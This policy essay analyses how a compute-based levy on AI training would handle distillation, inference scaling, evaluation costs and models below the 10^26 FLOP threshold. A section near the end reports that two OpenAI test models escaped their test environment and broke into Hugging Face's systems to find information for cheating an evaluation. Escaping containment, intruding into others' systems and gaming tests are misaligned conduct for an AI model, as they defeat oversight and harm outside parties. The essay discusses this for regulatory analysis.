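Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary widely. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put the saving at up to about tenfold, but much of their evidence compares students with their teachers. Orca, an early student of OpenAI's models, used a tenth of the compute of the model behind ChatGPT. This reflects Orca's smaller size, and would be a 90% saving only if Orca had performed equally well. The paper's most useful figure is for models with the same performance, where the best distilled models used 60% less compute than ordinary ones.

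Even a 60% reduction in compute can eliminate the levy on a model near the threshold. A model that would have needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP needs 8 × 10^25 with distillation, so its levy falls from $20 million to zero.

### A teacher and a student under the example levy

Suppose training a teacher model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and training its student took 10^24. At the rental prices used earlier, the teacher's training cost about $420 million and the student's about $1.4 million. The student is at one-hundredth of the threshold, so no levy is ever due on it, and the fund's revenue depends entirely on the teacher.

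| Case | Levy on the teacher | Levy on the student |
|---|---|---|
| One firm releases both models | $30 million | $0 |
| One firm releases only the student; levy due on training | $30 million | $0 |
| One firm releases only the student; levy due on release | $0 | $0 |
| An outside firm distils a teacher that the levy covers | $30 million, from the teacher's developer | $0 |
| An outside firm distils a teacher that the levy can't reach | $0 | $0 |

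Most distillation is of the kind in the first row. Anthropic points out that the leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The levy loses little revenue from this, because the developer has already paid it on the teacher. Charging for the student's own compute would raise another $100,000, or 0.3% of the teacher's bill. If evaluators had access to the student, they could pay for testing it out of the same $30 million. They have good reason to test it, since far more people may use the student than the teacher, and its safeguards may work less well.

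The reply is less convincing if the student replaces a second large training run. Suppose the firm also planned to train a second model conventionally at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but distills it instead at 8 × 10^25. The fund still receives $30 million for the teacher, but loses the $20 million it would have received for the second model.

The middle rows describe what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" teacher, which a firm trains above the threshold and never puts on the market. The firm distils it and sells only the student. If the levy falls due when a model goes on sale, it is false to reply that the firm has already paid the levy on the teacher. The fund gets nothing for a teacher that took $420 million of chip time, and the evaluators may not know it exists.

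No firm would train such a teacher just to avoid a $30 million levy, but a firm may well want one for its own research, or train one and then find it too slow and expensive to sell. Meta did something similar in April 2025, when it released Llama 4 Maverick but held back Behemoth, the much larger model it had used as a teacher. Based on Meta's figures, Behemoth's pretraining took roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP and Maverick's about 2 × 10^24. Behemoth was below the American threshold, but a teacher trained with a little more than twice as much compute would have exceeded it.

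Making the levy due on training rather than release mostly solves this, as long as the regulator finds out about the training. New York's amended act already covers developers from the start of training, and the risk summaries that large developers send the state deal with internal use of their models. But developers have to publish transparency reports only for frontier models they deploy. New York's office would therefore receive some information about the unreleased teacher but might receive none about the student that the public uses.

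Pistillo and Villalobos say that the loophole depends heavily on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and look for undeployed models. So far, regulators have few means of doing either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary scheme. None had an independent technical way to check whether developers had disclosed all relevant training runs or used distillation to stay below a threshold.

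Distillation by outside firms is harder to deal with. The teacher's developer pays $30 million, so the fund can still afford evaluations, but the student's developer contributes nothing while selling a competing product. If that developer would otherwise have trained its own model at the threshold, the fund loses $10 million. More importantly, the evaluators lose any claim to test the student. Anthropic argues that students made this way are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, such as its refusal to help develop biological weapons. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is plausible. A firm that collects answers about coding and science has no need to collect refusals, so its student can be more dangerous to release than the teacher even if it is less capable.

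The levy itself does little to encourage distillation, because a rival that distils avoids $420 million of chip time as well as the $30 million charge. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers cost $20,000. According to the American agencies, the Chinese firms paid less than the normal price by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

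The teacher's developer could reduce the problem by improving its defences, without any change to the levy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. A cut of that size would reduce the yield of a campaign of 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 million and 15 million. Even the lower figure is almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for R1's students, although a student probably needs more data to learn long agent tasks than to learn competition maths.

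In the last row of the table, the levy doesn't cover the teacher, perhaps because a foreign company trained it abroad and published its parameters. An American firm could download the teacher, use 10^24 FLOP to train a student to match its full set of output probabilities, and release the student without either company paying the levy.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to cover some of these students. Its original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had two definitions of a frontier model. One was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The other was a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, if the compute for the student cost more than $5 million. The legislators included the second definition so that the act would apply to companies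 like DeepSeek, according to Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. (SB 53 is California's frontier AI law.)

The clause would probably not have covered DeepSeek. Its duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, which is just over the minimum for a distilled model but far below $100 million. The teacher model also had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass that threshold in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, and DeepSeek had released R1 the month before.

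The student in the example would also have escaped, because its training cost only $1.4 million, below the $5 million floor. At the same prices, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The floor applied to the cost of the "final training run", so a developer that fine-tuned someone else's base model could have argued that only the fine-tuning counted.

The bill's definition of distillation left other gaps. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Training on a teacher's written answers is clearly supervised learning, but using the teacher as a judge in RL arguably isn't. A student as large as its teacher would not have met the definition, and developers of small students could have cited the capacity gap to argue that their models' capabilities weren't similar to the teacher's.

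Governor Hochul signed this version on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. They also adopted California's definition almost word for word. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

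Hochul's reasons were general. In her signing memo, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), the technology industry's local lobby group, welcomed this as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. In another part of the memo, reproduced in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she listed clarifications on safety frameworks, incident reports and a new office, but not on distillation. The distillation clause seems to have been dropped because California's law had no such clause, rather than because anyone in the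 governor's office had argued against it.

One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained that the governor's office had "just let China off the hook". In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Burgher Gray had argued that the state's attorney general has no practical way to obtain records or collect penalties from a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States. A levy would face the same difficulty, and a distillation clause that worked only against domestic firms would burden them while leaving foreign distillers alone. Domestic firms also distil models, however, and the clause could have covered their larger student models.

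Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two broader rules before New York's legislature passed its bill. One would cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whether or not the teacher is on the market. This resembles New York's clause without the $5 million floor. Under the example levy, it would bring in the student at 10^24 FLOP and charge $100,000 for its own compute, plus more if the levy also counted a share of the teacher's. Evaluators would gain a right to test the student, which is worth more than the money. But the rule works only if the regulator knows which model was the teacher, and a firm that used fraudulent accounts will not disclose it.

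Their other rule would lower the threshold tenfold for any distilled model, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States. The regulator would only need to establish that the model had a teacher, not identify it. The developer of the student model in the example would still pay nothing, because the model's training compute is a tenth of the lower threshold.

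## Compute used when a model answers

Reinforcement learning and distillation both add at least slightly to a model's training compute. Users can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. This inference compute does not count as training compute, so the example levy does not charge for it.

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the model's number of active parameters, just as in RL rollouts. A model with 200 billion active parameters therefore uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token reply. A 100,000-token answer, most of it reasoning that the user may never see, takes 4 × 10^16 FLOP, and 2.5 billion such answers use as much compute as a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

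Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, add a second term for attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to the text before it:

FLOP per generated token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × attention width × length of the text so far

With 100 layers and an attention width of 10,000, the second term averages 10^11 FLOP per token over a 100,000-token answer, which adds a quarter to the total. Many newer models use forms of attention that need less compute, so 2N is close enough for comparing levies.

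### Ways to spend more compute on an answer

The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to let the model write more before it answers. Reasoning models learn through RL to split a problem into steps, check the steps and start again when one fails. Accuracy tends to rise by a similar number of percentage points each time the amount of reasoning doubles, so steady gains require exponentially more compute, and eventually the gains stop.

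A user can also have the model attempt the same problem many times and pick one of the answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The user then needs a way to recognise the correct answer, which for code may be a set of tests. Without one, people often take the most common answer, which works only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. The most common answer rarely changes after a few dozen attempts.

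In search, the software generates several possible next steps, scores the partial solutions and uses more compute on the promising ones. Search raised the estimated Elo rating of the final version of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, from 3,055 to 5,185, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). A player with a 400-point Elo lead should win about ten games out of eleven. Search is harder with language, because text has far more possible continuations than Go has legal moves, and an unfinished proof or program is difficult to score.

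Agents combine these methods with tools. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that a single task can involve hundreds of calls to the model. Error messages and failed tests give the model information it could not get by reasoning alone. On long tasks, the history outgrows the amount of text the model can process at once, so the software replaces older parts with a summary, which loses some detail.

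In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured where agents' gains level off. They gave four coding agents 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program, and ran five sessions of up to 100 million tokens on each. They compared the agents with independent sampling, which has a known rate of improvement. If one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins ten times out of eleven. Independent sampling therefore gains 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute.

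Several agents initially improved faster than that, but all four were improving more slowly at the largest budgets. On a packing problem, Moonshot's Kimi agent fell behind the sampling rate after 38 million tokens. Splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions and keeping the best result beat one long session by 264 Elo points, enough to win about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then mostly refines it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents whose task was to train other models. On the hardest of three tests, about 14 million extra tokens helped the trained model solve only one more problem.

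An agent's token count can greatly overstate its compute, because each call resends the earlier history and the system can reuse stored results for most of it. In one of the 100-million-token Kimi sessions, only about 3 million tokens were new to the system. Anyone who wanted to charge for inference would have to choose between these figures.

### What early reasoning models gained

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the benefit of reasoning models as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve matched o1's score, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, which is probably o1's base model. The gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set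 of PhD-level science questions.

They did the same with two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition, and with two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates for the Claude pair ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. These estimates are rough because the researchers had few data points and had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement, including one that involves working out where a photograph was taken.

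The tenfold figure combines the effect of RL with the effect of longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two effects using the same two Claude models. He plotted the newer model's accuracy against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far the older model fell below that line at its own answer length. He attributed this gap to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

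| Test | Gain at equal answer length (RL) | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI had attributed the gain between the same two models about equally to training and inference. The two estimates differ partly because the newer model writes two to three times as much as the older one even with its extended reasoning switched off. Epoch AI counted the benefit of that extra text as an effect of training, while Ord counted it as inference. Epoch AI also compared the gains in multiples of pretraining compute, whereas Ord compared them in percentage points. Both results rest on one pair of models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about how the gains divide in current models.

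A levy on training compute collects little extra when a developer improves a model by training it to reason in longer answers. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied probably took less than 20% more training compute than their base models. The longer answers cost much more in total, but the developer or its customers pay for them after training, each time they use the model.

Heavier use of inference also doesn't always mean that inference is producing the gains. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model naturally uses more tokens to do a day's work than an hour's work. Redwood argues that inference is driving progress only if the model's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. It suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar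 relative cost. This is a hypothesis, which Redwood illustrates with invented data. If Redwood is right, total inference compute mainly measures how much work people give a model, and would be a poor guide to which models need testing.

### Tests at rising token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most systematic measurements. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, allowing far more tokens than evaluators usually do. They ran each task five times without feedback and five times with software feedback on whether each answer was right. The model could keep submitting new answers in both cases.

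| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

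Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already allow large budgets for them, so the budget increase was less than twofold. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the budget limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

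McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. This makes sense for code that a user can test, but it overstates the benefit to someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and only 9 when it didn't. An attacker trying to break into a computer usually gets this feedback, because the attack either works or fails.

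They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. With the shorter runs, the chance of at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with the shorter runs, which suggests that newer models make better use of a single long run.

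The effect is especially large in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The upward trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

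A levy based on training would charge the same for a model whether it manages 2-hour tasks or 14-hour tasks.

### Ord's argument and the replies

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argued that a shift to inference would stop rules based on training compute from working. It was written in February 2025, when leading developers were reportedly getting disappointing results from larger pretraining runs. The paper distinguished inference at deployment, when a customer uses the model, from inference during training, when a developer uses a model's output to build a better one.

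For deployment, he suggested a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Multiplying a model's inference compute by 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, counts as increasing its pretraining compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform almost as well as one trained with 10^27. This would be too expensive for most people to use on every question, but someone might pay for it on a few important tasks. Ord acknowledged that with existing methods, performance often stopped improving well before inference compute had been multiplied this much, but he expected developers to keep raising the limit.

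He saw a basic difficulty with adding inference to the threshold. The thresholds are meant to pick out "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", but one that included inference would depend on what each user did with the model.

The most detailed reply is *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so whether users could turn a 10^24 model into the equivalent of a 10^27 one matters a great deal to that proposal.

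Ruiloba Portilla grouped public test results by the models' estimated training compute and compared the best scores at each level of token use. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Gains from using more tokens levelled off in every half-year period, though usually at a higher token count for newer models. On GPQA Diamond, models could match others trained with about ten times as much compute if they used more tokens to answer. Ruiloba Portilla puts the increase at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times as many tokens, but the two token counts given in the post, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only about 14.

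The 1.4 figure is almost exactly the inverse of the 0.7 in Ord's rule (1/0.7 = 1.43). Ord and Ruiloba Portilla therefore agree on the exchange rate but disagree on the range over which it holds. The evidence that gains level off favours Ruiloba Portilla on the jump from 10^24 to 10^27, at least for current methods. But the analysis relies on estimated training compute for most closed models, covers mainly science and mathematics, and leaves out repeated sampling with selection. AISI's cybersecurity results also suggest that the observed limits may not be fixed, since the newest models keep improving as they use up to tens of millions of tokens.

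Ord's October 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is milder than his essay. It says that inference "complicates" the use of thresholds, but that regulators need not abandon them. The models with the most training compute can use extra inference too, so they are still likely to be the most capable.

This is a good reason to expect a threshold to keep covering the best models. It's less reassuring about models below the threshold, because an evaluator wants to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the existence of a better model doesn't change that. Even the modest exchange of inference compute for training compute that both authors accept matters for the levy. The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP owes nothing. If a user uses 25 times as much inference compute on a suitable task, the model may perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26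 FLOP, whose developer would owe $20 million.

Developers can also use inference during training. They can distil a model's best long-reasoned answers into a new model that gives answers of that quality directly, then repeat the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It played 25,000 games against itself using search, trained its network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and started again with the stronger network. Ord notes that no developer was known to have made this loop work for language models on a similar scale.

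Ruiloba Portilla finds this part of Ord's argument harder to dismiss, because generating the data is becoming so cheap. The cost of reaching a given score on one benchmark index fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same figures give factors from 27 to about 32,000.

This compute is easier to levy, since the developer uses it before release and can keep records. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters writes 10^13 tokens of training data for its successor. That takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, for a levy of $400,000 at the example rate. If the developer discards 24 tokens for every one it keeps, the total rises to 10^26 FLOP and the levy to $10 million. As with RL rollouts, the amount owed depends on whether the rule counts the compute used to generate text, and whether it includes text that is later discarded.

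### Why inference resists a levy on models

The example levy needs a number that is known when training ends and belongs to one model, and deployment inference has neither property. Nobody knows on release day how many people will use a model or how long its answers will be. If a levy added inference to the training total, every popular model would eventually cross the threshold. A regulator would not learn that a model was covered until the public had used it heavily, which is too late for an evaluation meant to come before release.

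Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that language models receive billions of queries a day. If the 200-billion-parameter model answered a billion of them daily in 1,000 tokens each, it would use 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reach 10^26 in about eight months. The levy would be $40,000 a day at the example rate. An attacker who spent a billion tokens trying to break into a bank with the same model would add at most about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or $40. The total would mostly reflect how popular a model was and would barely change with the use that worries evaluators.

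The developer may not know the total either. It can count tokens when customers use the model through its own service, but if it publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model on their own or rented chips. Ord observes that inference is much easier than training to spread across many data centres, so a regulator can't find it by watching the few largest ones.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers instead declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a single call, and that evaluators test the model at that budget. A developer could state this on release day, which makes it more practical than a running total. But a limit on each call doesn't limit the number of calls, and an agent can make hundreds of them. For models with published parameters, the declaration would only describe how the developer expects people to use them.

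### Higher costs for evaluators

Even if a levy doesn't count inference compute, some of its revenue will have to pay for it, because evaluators need inference compute to find out what a model can do. If an evaluator stops a model after 2 million tokens, they may conclude that the model can't carry out an attack it would complete with 30 million. Ord's GovAI report notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess the most advanced models.

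So far, each run has cost little. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each, but at the average price, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000. That is 0.05% of the $10 million that the example levy collects from a model at the threshold.

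Testing costs rise quickly with longer tasks. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. (It describes token use as roughly proportional to human time, but these round figures rise faster than that.) If a billion-token run costs 20 times as much as AISI's most expensive run, it costs $1,200, and 500 such runs cost $600,000. An evaluator that tested five versions of the model, for example with different tools or safeguards, would spend $3 million before paying any staff, which is nearly a third of the levy on a model at the threshold. The model's training compute, and therefore the levy, would be the same as when the tests cost $5,000.

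Evaluators can save some of this money. The price of running a model at a given level of ability is falling fast. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which ends an evaluation once the results are precise enough. It is also working on ways to predict a model's performance at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets. These predictions will be least reliable for tasks that a model solves only late in a long run, which AISI found made up about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks.

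Developers would pay the example levy only once, but evaluators would need to keep testing their models. Better agent software can let a model use more tokens productively long after its release, so an earlier evaluation can become out of date without any new training to charge for. The fund may also have to test more models below the threshold, whose developers pay nothing, because extra inference can make some of them dangerous enough to matter. A charge that divides actual costs among developers, as New York's assessment does, would rise with testing costs. If the levy were a fixed price per FLOP, lawmakers would have to keep raising the rate.

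## Which capable models fall below the thresholds

The leading laboratories usually keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The example levy would raise nothing from any model below 10^26 FLOP.

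### Anthropic's disclosure

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes RL and other post-training. The levy would therefore miss these models even if it counted every stage of their own training.

McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement. He also expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. If he is right, a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP will miss a larger number of capable models each year.

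If six models fell just below the threshold, the fund would lose less than $60 million in revenue, so the lost coverage probably matters more.

McCandlish did not name the models, give a compute total for any of them or explain how Anthropic counts compute. The counting method could determine whether a model near the threshold falls below it. Anthropic may or may not include the compute for generating rollouts, including those it discarded, or for a teacher model whose outputs it used. If it built one model by continuing to train an earlier one, it may have counted the earlier model's compute again or left it out.

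Number formats create a further ambiguity. Chips typically do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so engineers sometimes convert one into the other. A developer that performed 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic could describe them as equivalent to 7.5 × 10^25 in 16-bit arithmetic. If the levy used the converted figure, the developer would owe nothing instead of $15 million. The American state laws refer to operations without specifying a number format, which suggests that the unconverted figure is the right one.

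McCandlish said that Anthropic wants large developers' models covered from 10^25 FLOP, and that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for efficiency, but his statement also gave its critics an argument for regulating it more heavily. He has no access to competitors' figures, so his statement is weak evidence about OpenAI, Google or xAI, whose models of similar ability may have taken much more compute.

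It also covers only released models. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published the same day, charts Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any RL. The chart includes three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On Anthropic's overall capability score, the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

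Nobody can work out those models' compute from the chart alone, because a developer can lower the loss with more compute or better methods. Collecting a levy due on training would therefore require compute totals from Anthropic. If the levy were due on release instead, it would not yet apply to the internal models.

### How many models exceed 10^26 FLOP

In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Other large laboratories seemed likely to follow soon. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. It projected that about ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. Ten models at exactly 10^26 FLOP would raise $100 million under the example levy.

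These counts rely on outsiders' estimates for most closed models, and McCandlish said people generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. If analysts have made the same mistake about other companies, fewer models exceed the thresholds than estimated, and the levy would raise less.

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates training compute from chip performance and the prices companies charge, had to revise his own figures. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per parameter. After McCandlish's statement, he lowered the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The formula for pretraining compute gives:

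earlier guess: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

revised guess: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

The levy on such a model would be $30 million under the earlier guess and zero under the revised one. Both sets of assumptions seemed reasonable to a careful outsider, so a regulator could not rely on outside estimates to bill developers. It would need the developer's own figures and a way to check them.

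Nesov thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably fell below 10^26 FLOP, and possibly Opus 5.0 as well. He notes that McCandlish's statement is compatible with larger totals for Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He uses a working figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, which would mean a levy of $30 million. He guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the larger pretraining run that he says Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, which would mean a levy of $150 million. These are one commenter's estimates, and McCandlish's word "most" doesn't by itself establish that any Claude model exceeded the threshold.

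Forum user backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov, another forum user, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He estimates that methods developed since Fable 5.0's pretraining make training about three times as efficient. A developer using them would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0.

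If Nesov's guesses are right, a new model as capable as Fable 5.0 would be exactly at the threshold and owe $10 million instead of $30 million. One more small efficiency improvement would exempt it from the levy. The threshold is still defensible today if the main worry is models at Fable's level, though probably not for long. Anyone who thinks the Opus 4 models already needed independent testing would find it too high.

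### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, as California's SB 53 did not require it to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

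According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone had left the incident outside regulation. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, gave a different reason. He told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He was referring to the law's definition of a reportable incident, which is separate from its compute threshold.

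SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

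The fourth category excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause damage above $1 billion. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that the first three categories did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in and doubted that the fourth did.

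OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the break-in, because it fits none of the four incident categories. That would still be true if California's threshold had been 10^25 operations. Compute could have been a second reason, because all four categories concern frontier models or their risks, and a frontier model has to exceed 10^26 operations. OpenAI does not appear to have published the two models' compute.

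An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations but defined incidents more broadly. It would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

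In November, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends changes to the state's laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The list doesn't include a change to the compute threshold, which fits Snow's explanation better than McCandlish's.

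However, the list includes baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopts them, some duties would apply to developers that have never trained a model near 10^26 FLOP. That would partly address McCandlish's broader concern, though he seems to have chosen the wrong example.

OpenAI has proposed its own amendment to SB 53, which would apply the law to frontier models during training and evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

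The incident is poor evidence that a compute-based levy would miss the companies that matter. OpenAI had probably already trained models above 10^26 FLOP, so it would have been paying the levy. The evaluators would have had difficulty getting access to two models still under internal testing, and money collected on OpenAI's released models would not have given them that access.

### Charging by model or by developer

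Suppose a company releases five models in a year. The largest took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, like Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0, and the other four took 7 × 10^25 each, like his revised guess for Opus 4. The example levy charges $30 million for the largest model and nothing for the rest.

If the levy instead applied by developer, one model above the threshold would make the company liable for all its training compute. It would owe $58 million on a total of 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The per-model levy collects about half as much and gives evaluators no claim on four of the five models.

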